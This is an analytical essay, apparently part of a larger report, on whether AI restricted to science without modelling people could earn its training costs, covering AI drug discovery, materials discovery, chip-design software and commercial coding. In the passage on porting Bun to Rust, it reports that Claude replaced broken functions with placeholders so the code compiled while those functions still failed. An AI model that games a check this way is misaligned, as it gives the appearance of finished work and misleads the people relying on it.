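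Isomorphic has no trial results. It planned to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then postponed this to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). When it announced its $5 billion funding round in November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported only preclinical results and gave no date for the first human dose.

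*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers, Bruens and colleagues, 2024) found that, across the industry, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 had succeeded (88%). In Phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded (40%). For all drugs between 2011 and 2020, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, reports success rates of 52% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II.

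The Phase I result is probably a real improvement, though companies may also have started with easier targets. The Phase II result could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and the true rate were 29%, four or more of ten drugs would still succeed about a third of the time.

If both rates hold, and AI-discovered drugs do as well as others in Phase III and in regulatory review, about 18% of those entering trials would reach the market, compared with 8% of all drugs. In the earlier example, one in ten candidates succeeded. Raising that rate to 18% would increase the present value of the royalty contract from $559 million to about $930 million, but it would still take more than two such sets of ten candidates to pay a $2 billion training bill.

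### GNoME, the A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

Materials don't need clinical trials, so a science-only AI might earn money from them sooner. The best-known attempt to find them by computer is DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2023). GNoME generates possible crystals and estimates their energy with a neural network. The team then checked promising ones with slower physics calculations. They counted a crystal as stable if breaking up into other known compounds would not lower its energy. They found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with compounds in earlier data, and about 381,000 of these were still stable when also compared with each other. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

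DeepMind gave the 381,000 structures to researchers for free, so it earned nothing from them directly. Their value is also unclear. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds. They also objected to calling the compounds materials, since nobody had shown that the compounds did anything useful.

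The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make predicted compounds without human help. Its robots mixed and heated powders, software identified the products from X-ray patterns, and the system changed the recipe if an attempt failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

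*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu, Stiles and colleagues, 2024) rechecked the A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions gave each element its own place in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share places at random, and the result may be a mixture that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this had happened with about two thirds of the claimed successes, and that the software read X-ray patterns too poorly to detect it. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could do the analysis better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

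The dispute bears on Shah's partial exception for tasks that come with their own test. Stability seems to be such a test, and a computer can apply it millions of times. But buyers want a battery that lasts longer or a magnet that needs no rare metals, and stability is very weak evidence that a material will provide either. An AI that optimises for stability can therefore produce a long list of materials that nobody will pay for.

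Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into companies that combine AI with automated laboratories. Periodic Labs, whose founders include one of GNoME's leaders, started with $300 million in September 2025. By that October, Lila Sciences, which works on both drugs and materials, had raised about $550 million, and CuspAI, a British company that designs materials, had raised about $130 million. None announced revenue along with the funding, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Periodic's founders said at its launch that they were helping a chip manufacturer whose products were overheating. Such work could bring in fees within months, whereas the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new class of material takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use.

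### Why better design raises income slowly

Designing the molecule now takes up a small part of the time needed to develop a drug. Insilico took about 18 months to get from looking for a target for rentosertib to choosing the molecule, in early 2021. If Xu's estimate is right, approval will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so trials and the preparation for them will have taken more than eight years. Recursion found its cancer drug REC-1245 within 18 months, after screening only 204 compounds. The drug is still in its first trial. By August 2026, 12 patients had received the more promising doses and tumours had shrunk substantially in three of them, although one of those responses was unconfirmed.

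Demis Hassabis, who runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic, has said he hopes to cut the discovery stage from an average of five years to two. At a discount rate of 10%, money that arrives three years sooner is worth a third more. In the earlier example, that would raise the present value of the royalty contract from $559 million to about $710 million, a smaller gain than raising the success rate to 18% would bring. A developer would therefore gain more by choosing better targets than by speeding up discovery, since a drug that acts on the wrong target fails in Phase II however well it fits that target.

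Insilico's profit is a partial exception to this pattern, because partners pay for promising molecules years before anyone knows whether they work. But those payments depend on how partners expect later trials to go. Partners will probably offer less up front if rentosertib and similar drugs fail in Phase III. If the drugs succeed, Insilico could charge more for its next molecules without waiting for royalties.

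Materials companies face the same delay for different reasons. A manufacturer has to find out whether it can make a new compound by the tonne at a reasonable price, then test whether it lasts for years in a real product. Better predictions reduce the number of failed attempts, but they don't shorten a five-year durability test.

### Whether stronger models will change the record

Optimists reply that this record mostly reflects old technology, and the dates support them. Insilico chose the rentosertib molecule before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, and most of the drugs that Jayatunga and colleagues counted must have been designed by around 2022. At the time, none of these companies had access to anything like the AI agents of 2026.

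The tools have improved. Isomorphic's current design engine, IsoDDE, places a small molecule correctly in a protein about half the time in the hardest cases, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion* (Buntz, 2026) puts its accuracy on the surfaces where antibodies meet their targets at roughly 76%, compared with 48%. These are Isomorphic's own results, and The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has replicated them independently. Buntz also reports that the free rivals to AlphaFold 3 have not caught up with IsoDDE.

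Companies may also be starting human trials sooner. Insilico Medicine nominated a new painkiller, ISM9528, in July 2026 and gave it to a person by early December, according to its Chinese-language release *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026). The study was exploratory, and Insilico's founder took part as a healthy volunteer, so it may not indicate how quickly a normal trial could start.

Better prediction of how molecules bind helps most with making a drug that reaches its target without affecting other proteins. That should improve Phase I results, which were already good. Better binding prediction helps less with showing whether blocking the target will help patients, which Phase II tests. Recursion's work for Genentech addresses that problem directly, but it has produced only one target so far. Isomorphic also plans to work with partners on how diseases arise, which suggests it sees the same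 problem.

A clear improvement in Phase II success rates would support the optimists. Suppose 30 drugs designed with 2026 AI models complete Phase II. If their true success rate were still 29%, 15 or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so that many successes would be strong evidence that AI had raised the rate. The results probably won't be available before the early 2030s.

The terms of new deals will give an earlier but weaker sign. If partners become convinced that AI-designed drugs work more often, they should guarantee a larger share of each deal's total value. Insilico's deals in 2026 guaranteed a little more than Isomorphic's did in 2024, but they covered different kinds of project. In February 2025, after a year of working with Isomorphic, Novartis added up to three programmes to their contract on the original financial terms.

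For materials, the equivalent evidence would be a manufacturer buying large quantities of an AI-designed compound year after year. A longer list of stable crystals would be very weak evidence.

### Which of this work needs a model of people

The systems that predict how proteins fold, how molecules bind and whether crystals are stable have no obvious need to model people, but much of the work that turns their output into income requires it. Drug companies have to persuade patients to join a trial and keep taking the drug, and they have to negotiate with regulators. Recursion, for example, has been discussing with the US Food and Drug Administration which result should count as the main measure of success for REC-4881, because few earlier drugs for the disease provide a precedent. Companies also have to convince partners and investors long before a drug is finished, and then sell it to doctors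 and insurers.

People now do nearly all of this work, and a developer of science-only AI could employ them too or leave the work to a partner. Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes a November 2026 agreement under which it designs molecules against a cancer target and MSD is responsible for preclinical work, trials, manufacturing and sales. Isomorphic receives an up-front payment, milestone payments and royalties, and can choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. The partner keeps most of the income in such an arrangement, but mainly because it pays for the trials and bears the risk that they fail.

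The ban on modelling people would cause more trouble where the science itself depends on how people think. In a trial of a painkiller such as ISM9528, patients report how much pain they feel, and those who expect relief often feel better on a placebo. A science-only AI could design the molecule, but it would be poorly equipped to predict the placebo response or design a trial that allows for it. This limitation hardly matters for cancer drugs and batteries.

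## Checking them against chip-design and scientific software

Most AI drug companies have lost money trying to profit from discoveries. Other companies sell tools to scientists and engineers instead, and some have been profitable for decades. The largest group makes electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design computer chips. Its customers pay reliably, which is encouraging for a science-only AI, but the market is small. The whole EDA industry took in about $22.5 billion in the year to June 2026, as much as Anthropic takes in over four months at its third-quarter rate.

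### What chip designers buy

A large chip has billions of transistors, so engineers can't draw it by hand. They describe what it should do in a language much like a programming language, and then use software to:

1. simulate the description, to find out whether the chip would behave as intended
2. translate it into logic gates, the small circuits that carry out operations such as AND and OR
3. decide where each gate goes and how to wire the gates together
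4. check that signals arrive on time, that the chip doesn't use too much power and that a factory can make it

The engineers then send the layout to a foundry, a company such as TSMC that makes chips for other firms. Chip design is close to ideal work for a science-only AI because nearly every step has its own test, though people still have to decide what the chip is for.

EDA companies also sell ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP, which customers build into their own chips. According to *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q2 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade group, ESD Alliance, design tools brought in 57% of that quarter's revenue, IP 39% and services 4%. At that rate, the tools alone bring in about $13 billion a year.

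### What the tool makers earn

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens are the three main suppliers of chip-design software. Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $7.05 billion for the year to October 2025. The table gives the forecasts that Synopsys (2026) and Cadence (2026) published for the following year.

| | Synopsys, year to October 2026 | Cadence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
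| Revenue the year before | $7.05 billion | about $5.3 billion |
| Operating margin, standard accounting | 10.4% | 28–29% |
| Operating margin, companies' adjusted measure | 41.5% | 44–45% |
| Research and development, share of revenue | 30% (first nine months) | 33% (in 2024) |

The adjusted margin leaves out several costs, including those of acquisitions and of paying staff in shares. Paying staff in shares is a real cost, and if we count it but still leave out the others, Synopsys has a margin of about 32%, which is very good for a company that spends so much on research.

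Synopsys is on course to spend about $2.8 billion on research and development this year, more than the $2 billion training bill in the earlier examples. Sales to technical customers can evidently cover fixed costs of that size. But Synopsys needs much of that money to keep its existing tools working with each new manufacturing process, so it could not just spend it all on training an AI. It also spends 16% of its revenue on sales and marketing, work that a science-only developer would have to leave to people.

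About $3 billion of the Synopsys forecast comes from Ansys, whose software simulates heat, stress, airflow and electromagnetic fields in products such as engines and aircraft. Synopsys agreed to buy Ansys for about $35 billion in January 2024 and completed the purchase in July 2025, according to Webull's *Synopsys (SNPS.US) “AI shift” strategy paid off*. The price was nearly 12 times the revenue Synopsys now expects from Ansys in a year, which a buyer would pay only if it expected customers to stay for a long time.

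Other technical software companies have similar finances. PTC, which makes software for designing products and managing the design data, had an adjusted margin of 46.7% on revenue of $2.73 billion in its latest financial year, according to Zacks' *PTC Q4 Earnings & Revenues Beat Estimates, ARR Growth Strong* (2026). However, its revenue hardly grew. MathWorks, a private company that makes the numerical computing language MATLAB, takes in roughly $1.5 billion a year.

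The EDA industry, Ansys, PTC and MathWorks together bring in about $30 billion a year. Autodesk and Dassault Systèmes, which sell design software for buildings and machines, add roughly $13 billion. With Siemens's mechanical software and many smaller firms, the technical software market is probably worth around $50 billion a year. This market is smaller than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion, and a new supplier would win only part of it.

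The tool makers also receive little of the value their customers produce. The EDA industry's revenue in 2025 was about $21.2 billion, or 2.7% of the year's $795.6 billion in chip sales. Libnanews' *WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports a forecast of $1.8 trillion in chip sales for 2026. If EDA revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the first half, the industry's share will fall to 1.3%. Memory chips account for most of the increase in sales, partly because their prices have risen. Without memory, the share falls less, from 3.8% to 2.9%. Nearly all the extra money from the AI boom went to chipmakers, even though they could not have designed their products without this software.

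### Why customers stay

Customers usually sign multi-year contracts. Cadence has a backlog (signed orders not yet counted as revenue) of $8.2 billion, equal to about 15 months of sales. Deora (2026), in *Can Cadence's Record $8.2B Backlog Sustain Its Growth Momentum?*, puts the Synopsys backlog at $10.9 billion and says 82% of its revenue is recurring. A science-only developer could offer similar contracts, but customers would have to want to renew them.

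The strongest reason for renewing is the cost of a failed chip. The stencils a foundry uses to print the circuit, called masks, can cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and correcting a mistake may delay the product by months. Few engineering managers would risk that to save money on software. This caution would count against a science-only AI at first, because it would have no track record. The same caution might help it later, once it had one, although customers may put most of their trust in the tool that checks the design, whichever AI produced it.

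Foundries reinforce the habit by certifying tools. TSMC tests whether a tool's predictions match what its factories produce, and supplies files that describe each manufacturing process in forms the established tools can read. A newcomer with few customers has to persuade the foundry to do this work. A science-only AI could avoid the problem by running certified tools, but it would need a licence from the companies that own them.

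Training also keeps customers loyal. Many engineers learn MATLAB at university and spend years building up programs written in it. GNU Octave, a free alternative, runs much of the same code but has not displaced MATLAB. Customers can instruct an AI in ordinary language, however, so a rival AI would take little time to learn. AI might even weaken the established software companies, since an agent that can use any company's tools makes it easier for customers to switch.

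File formats are a similar obstacle. Foundries accept finished layouts in standard formats, but a design team also has years of scripts, settings and unfinished designs that work properly only in one company's tools. An AI that is good at programming could translate much of this, though someone would have to check the result. A science-only AI could tie customers to it in a similar way by keeping a record of each one's past projects and learning from it, if they could not easily take the record elsewhere.

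The developer could copy the contracts most easily of these advantages, and it might eventually earn the trust. It would have to get access to certified tools from the incumbents. The incumbents survived decades of mergers and failures, so their margins don't reliably indicate what a newcomer would earn.

### Schrödinger's two kinds of income

Schrödinger, a New York company, is the closest comparison for a science-only AI because it has tried both business models. Its software uses physics and machine learning to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, and drug companies pay for licences. Schrödinger also uses the software to look for drugs, with partners and on its own.

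Schrödinger's software revenue grew from about $159 million in 2023 to $180 million in 2024, while its drug discovery revenue fell from about $58 million to $27 million. Schrödinger had co-founded Nimbus, which sold a psoriasis drug to Takeda for $4 billion up front. Its stake in Nimbus brought in about $147 million in 2023, so one drug earned it nearly as much as a year of software sales. Schrödinger made a profit of about $41 million in 2023 and lost $187 million in 2024.

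In August 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing its own leukaemia drug after two patients in a trial died, apparently because of the treatment. That November it said it would no longer take new drugs into trials on its own. It has therefore moved towards selling tools and leaving the expensive part of drug development to partners.

This supports the view that tools bring in steadier income than discoveries. But Schrödinger spent about $200 million on research and development in 2024, more than its software brought in, although part of that went to developing its own drugs. Its software revenue would have covered only 9% of a $2 billion training bill. A better model might sell for more, but it would have to sell for many times more to cover that bill.

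### How AI is entering the market

Synopsys has sold an AI tool called DSO.ai since 2020. It tries different settings for chip-design software, measures the speed, power use and size of the resulting chip, and uses the results to choose what to try next. It does not need to model people, so it is a science-only AI that customers already buy, though it is smaller than the training-cost test requires.

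The newer products use language models. Cadence launched a set of specialised models called Maestro in 2026, and says that in early tests they gave results up to 30% better than general-purpose models while using tokens five times as efficiently. If independent tests confirm this, specialised models could compete in chip design. A specialised model may still model people, however, because a company can make one by training a general-purpose model further.

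Synopsys (2026) announced in September that it would develop GPT-Synopsys with OpenAI, the maker of a general assistant. General-purpose models can already run chip-design tools through agents, but Synopsys wants a model that uses them like an expert. An engineer would set a goal, such as lower power use, and the model would run the tools, read the results, change the design and repeat until it had something for the engineer to review. OpenAI will license the tools to develop the model, host the service on its own infrastructure and share the revenue. The companies have announced early work with customers but no results.

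GPT-Synopsys resembles reading (c) of the restriction, under which a developer trains any model it likes and sells it only for technical work. OpenAI can spread its costs across many kinds of customers, so a science-only developer would have to offer a better model or match OpenAI's price with only scientific customers to cover its costs.

If customers eventually spent as much on AI to run the tools as they now spend on the tools, and the AI developer kept half of that spending, it would earn about $6.5 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue. That could support a substantial company, but this estimate assumes that one developer wins the whole market.

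Investors are backing newcomers too. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders had worked on AI for chip layout at Google, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-leads, started with $6.2 billion in November 2025 to build AI for engineering and manufacturing. These sums reflect investors' hopes, and it is too early to say what customers will pay.

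### Whether cheaper engineering would enlarge the market

An optimist could object that software spending is the wrong measure, because firms could pay for an AI that does an engineer's work with money they now spend on wages. American firms spend roughly $670 billion a year on research staff alone, about 13 times the technical software market. Firms would also buy more engineering if it became much cheaper.

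Whether they would spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If the price falls by a factor of *k*, they buy *k*^ε times as much, so their spending changes by a factor of *k*^(ε − 1). A tenth of that research work now costs $67 billion. If AI did it at a tenth of the price, customers would spend $21 billion if ε is 0.5, $67 billion if ε is 1, and $212 billion if ε is 1.5. So the optimist may be right, but only if demand is quite elastic.

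Even then, much of the new money could go to other suppliers. Suppose a chip project costs $100 million, made up of $60 million for engineers, $15 million for design software, and $25 million for masks and testing. AI cuts the cost of the engineers' work to $6 million, so the project costs $46 million. If ε is 1.5, firms start about 3.2 times as many projects. For each original project, the tool maker's income rises from $15 million to $48 million, and spending on masks and testing from $25 million to $80 million. The AI developer gets only $19 million. It would get $51 million if it could charge half what the engineers cost, but general assistants that do the same work would push the price down.

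Some evidence suggests that tool makers do benefit. Deora reports that demand for Cadence's AI agents is increasing sales of the tools the agents run. TradingPedia's *Synopsys Extends Rally on Cloud, AI, and Capital Moves* (2026) reports a forecast that Synopsys's revenue will rise roughly 15% in its next financial year, to about $11.15 billion. But chipmakers are also designing more chips to sell to AI companies, and ETN's *Tekoäly vauhdittaa piirisuunnittelun työkalumarkkinoita* points out that the industry's figures don't show how much of the growth AI caused.

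A developer could keep more of the gain by owning something that each new chip needs. In September 2026, Synopsys signed an agreement with Amazon worth more than $1 billion over several years. It combines licence fees with royalties, so Synopsys (2026) expects its income to grow as Amazon makes more chips. The royalty model is for IP, the design blocks that become part of the chip. A customer is much more likely to accept a royalty on a component than on the software that helped to design it. A science-only AI could design such blocks for its developer to sell, in a market already worth about $2.2 billion a quarter. The developer would still have to prove that the blocks worked in real chips, and Synopsys and Arm have a long head start.

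## Testing whether commercial software can be written without modelling its users

Chip-design software has reliable customers but a small market, and the market for commercial software as a whole is much larger. The earlier sections estimated that a science-only AI could have kept about $1.7 billion of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 without software work, and $13 billion to $23 billion with it. Those estimates assumed that such an AI could do either all software work or none. The true answer is probably in between, because some programs only have to pass a test while others have to suit the people who use them.

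### What each stage of a project requires

Most commercial projects go through eight stages, though teams often work on several at once.

| Stage | Knowledge of people it uses | What might replace that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | What customers need, including what they forget to mention | Interviews by a person |
| Specification | Which of several possible meanings the customer intended | Examples that the customer approves |
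| Interface | What users will notice, understand and expect | Fixed design rules |
| Code | How colleagues will read and change it | Automatic scores for speed and accuracy |
| Tests | Which behaviour matters, and which mistakes are likely | An older version of the program, or a formal rule |
| Review | What the author meant and what the team will accept | Automatic searches for bugs |
| Documentation | What the reader already knows | Lists of functions extracted from the code |
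| Maintenance | Whether a complaint points to a bug or a misunderstanding | A test that reproduces the fault |

A science-only AI would do worst at the first three stages and at documentation, which consist largely of guessing what someone else wants or knows. How well it would do at coding, testing and maintenance depends more on the program. A computer can check that a file-compression program restores the same file, but there is no such test for a program that decides which products a shopper sees first.

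### How developers spend their time

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey in which 484 of the 6,000 Microsoft developers invited described how they had spent the previous week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. These figures are probably medians, because they add up to only 43% and the other eleven activities on the list, all smaller, could hardly fill the rest of an average week. The survey covered only Microsoft, during a security drive that may have taken time away from coding.

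Other studies give very different figures because they define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey that put coding at more than 60% of working time, counting debugging, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and similar work. In *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), 51% of developers spent more than an hour a day in meetings and 41% spent that long on messages. The activities that matter to a developer of AI are those customers pay AI to do, at present coding, debugging, design and review much more than meetings.

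It is harder to find out how often software fails because its makers misunderstood what people wanted. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that engineers should treat users as part of the system and consider whether bad design caused an apparent user error. The committee also found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails and how badly, according to the National Academies Press summary, so any precise percentage for failures due to wrong requirements is suspect.

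A small experiment suggests that such misunderstandings are common. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The customer might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want every repeated number gone, leaving 1, 3, 4. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks came from benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on real projects.

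### Programs that come with a score

The strongest evidence that valuable software work can do without a model of users comes from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

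1. It picks earlier versions of the program from a database.
2. It asks a language model to suggest changes.
3. It runs the changed program through the evaluator.
4. It stores the promising versions for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. If cost falls in line with time, that would save $20 million on a $2 billion training bill. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although other design software independently found the same saving. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut by 20% the extra data one of Google's databases writes to storage, and suggested compiler changes that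 reduced the space software takes up by nearly 9%. These are the company's own figures, but engineers can measure such gains directly, and none of the scores depends on what anyone thinks.

Numerical code is similar. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to speed up code for its Frontier supercomputer, with rules for numerical accuracy as the test, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

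Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, is a still stronger test. Lahiri describes a system, 3DGen, that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications. Another tool then generated code from these specifications, with a proof of correctness. The proof covers every possible input, so the programmer does not have to guess what an attacker might send.

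AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and it works better with stronger language models. Its results show that the tasks do not require a model of users, but not that an AI without such a model could do them. That depends on how much ability an AI loses when general data is left out of its training.

People still do important parts of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on encryption code, describes a programmer who supplies expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator. At JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, engineers choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

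An AI can also learn about people from the scores it is given. The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to copy the human decisions that run its supply chain, and the advertising group WPP used it to predict which campaigns would succeed. An AI that optimised a checkout page for sales would learn what influences shoppers, even if it started with no knowledge of psychology. In Google's commercial version of AlphaEvolve, customers run the evaluator wherever they like and send back only the scores. The seller of a science-only AI would need to know what those scores measured, and customers might not want to tell it.

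### What the old program supplied in the Bun port

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer oversaw the port of 535,496 lines, which took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. It would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

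Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first draft took about two days, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that none of it compiled. Claude then worked through the compiler's error messages and the failing tests.

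The tests were written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so they worked with either version of Bun. They made between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks, depending on the operating system, and Sumner says he neither skipped nor deleted any. Together, the tests and the old code recorded five years of decisions about what users wanted. Claude could reproduce those decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

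Even so, the tests did not cover everything. When Sumner asked for the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the broken functions with placeholders, so the code compiled but those functions still didn't work. After the whole test suite had passed, users and developers found 19 new bugs, all since fixed. One made a menu display the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", an error that a person would notice at once but that no test had checked for.

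The port used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already uses the port in its products.

A port is also unusually easy to specify, because the new program should do what the old one did. Lahiri points out that most software development changes existing code. For such changes, the old tests show which behaviour to preserve, but someone still has to decide what the new behaviour should be.

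### Code that other people have to read

Programmers write for colleagues as well as for computers, so choosing a good name for a function means predicting what a reader will assume. Programmers expect a function called `get_price` to look up a price and leave it unchanged. A compiler will accept a function of that name that raises the price by 10%, but the next programmer to use it may cause a serious bug.

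Team conventions cause similar difficulties. Sumner mentions that Google's C++ style guide runs to 31,000 words, and that teams have traditionally relied on code review to enforce such guides. Software can check rules about spacing or forbidden functions, but it can't easily check whether an explanation is clear or whether a change fits how a team likes to work. *Knowledge Activation* proposes writing down a team's knowledge as "skills" for coding agents. That would help a science-only AI if the team could put most of what it knows into words.

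Readable code is worth money. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's short scheduling rule to a neural network partly because engineers could understand the rule, debug it and predict its behaviour. Sumner had Claude keep the Rust version of Bun close to the original so that his team could maintain it.

However, a system can make much of its code readable by imitation, for example by copying the naming pattern of the surrounding code without knowing why readers like it. If AI also does the later maintenance, people may seldom read the code, and its style will matter less. That would undermine the safety case, though, because Kumar and Garrabrant wanted reviewers to be able to trust their own judgement of an AI's work, which requires code that reviewers can follow.

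In reading (b), the developer trains the model and then removes its ability to model people. Knowing what programmers expect of the name `get_price` is a small piece of knowledge about what people think. Removing all such knowledge will make the model write worse code, but if the developer leaves it in, someone has to decide how much knowledge of programmers is safe.

### Who could write the specification

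If a person turned every request into a precise specification, a science-only AI would not need to understand the customer. But it would be hard to know whether the specification was right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that a specification will often allow programs the customer would not accept, because customers leave some of their wishes out of the description. The AI could then prove that a program meets the specification even though the customer would reject it.

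Experts make this mistake too. In one of Lahiri's examples, reviewers labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required only that every element of the answer appear in both lists and that none be repeated, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Automatic checks can catch such gaps by altering correct answers and counting how many altered answers the specification rejects. But somebody has to supply the correct answers first, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

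TiCoder chooses its questions by looking for differences in what candidate programs do, which takes little psychology. A science-only AI could use this method, but Shah's argument about information implies that it would need many answers. If a feature involves 12 independent yes-or-no choices, the AI has to ask about all 12, whereas a general assistant might guess ten from custom and ask about two. The science-only AI also has to think of all 12 choices, because its candidate programs won't differ on any it misses, so it won't ask about them.

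A separate program could do the asking and guessing. *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation* (2025) proposes three agents: an Analyst that uncovers unstated requirements, a Formalizer that makes them precise, and a Coder that writes and verifies the program. The Coder could be a science-only AI. The Analyst would need a model of people, but it could be a much weaker system than the Coder, and people could inspect the specification passed between the two. This looks like the most promising compromise for safety, but it is commercially weak because a customer who has bought a general assistant to act as Analyst can ask it to write the code as well.

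### Adding refunds to an online shop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a general assistant to add a refund feature. The assistant would read the shop's code and assume that money should go back to the original card and that only staff can approve refunds. It might ask whether there is a time limit. Then it would write the code, the button, the email to the customer and the tests.

For a science-only AI, an analyst would first have to write rules such as these:

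- The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.
- Sending the same request twice produces only one refund.
- Only staff with permission can approve a refund.
- Nobody can approve a refund more than 30 days after delivery.

These rules are easy to test, but they do not determine how much to refund. Suppose a customer buys three shirts at $20 each, uses a voucher for $12 off orders over $50, and pays $48. If she returns one shirt, the rules would allow the shop to refund the full $20, or $16 (a third of what she paid), or $8, since the two shirts she keeps would have cost $40 without the voucher. A science-only AI could find this case by comparing candidate programs and then ask the owner to choose. It could not tell the owner that an $8 refund would probably annoy customers. Someone else would also have to design the button and write the email that turns down a late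 request.

The table gives invented but plausible hours of human work, at $75 an hour.

| | No AI | General assistant | Science-only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the rules | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Interface and messages | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Code and tests | 22 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Review | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Cost of human work | $3,000 | $300 | $1,500 |

The science-only AI would halve the cost, so the shop would pay up to $1,500 for it if nothing better were available. If the shop could buy a general assistant for $20, it would not use the science-only AI even for free, because the extra human work would cost $1,200. The extra cost per customer shrinks when many customers share a specification. A company that provides the same refund system to 1,000 shops would spend only $1.20 more per shop, plus the cost of any local variations. Precise rules may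 be worth paying for anyway in software like this, where a mistake moves money.

### How much of the work is open

The Microsoft survey has figures for four technical activities, which can serve as rough weights. Excluding meetings, coding makes up 35% of the total, debugging 29%, design 19% and review 16%. The ranges below are judgements about how much of each activity a science-only AI could do if people supplied the specifications.

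| Activity | (a) No data about people | (b) Ability to model people removed | (c) General model, restricted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5–25% | 30–75% | 75–100% |
| Debugging | 5–30% | 50–90% | 90–100% |
| Design | 0–5% | 10–40% | 40–100% |
| Review | 5–20% | 20–60% | 60–100% |
| Weighted total | 4–22% | 30–70% | 70–100% |

Reading (a) scores lowest because most existing code is full of names and comments that people wrote for other people. A strict developer would have to exclude that code and train on proofs, machine-generated programs and automatic scores. That might be enough for compilers and numerical code, but nobody has shown that this works at commercial scale.

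Under reading (b), the lower figures apply if the AI can work only where good tests already exist, as with AlphaEvolve and Bun. The higher figures apply if analysts can specify most of the logic behind a business application and the model can still write readable code after the removal. The range is wide mainly because there is no good measure of how much commercial coding comes with good tests.

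Reading (c) puts no limit on the model's ability, so the answer depends on the terms of sale. The lower figures assume that the terms forbid work on interfaces and decisions about what users want. If the terms allowed only scientific software, they would cover almost no commercial work.

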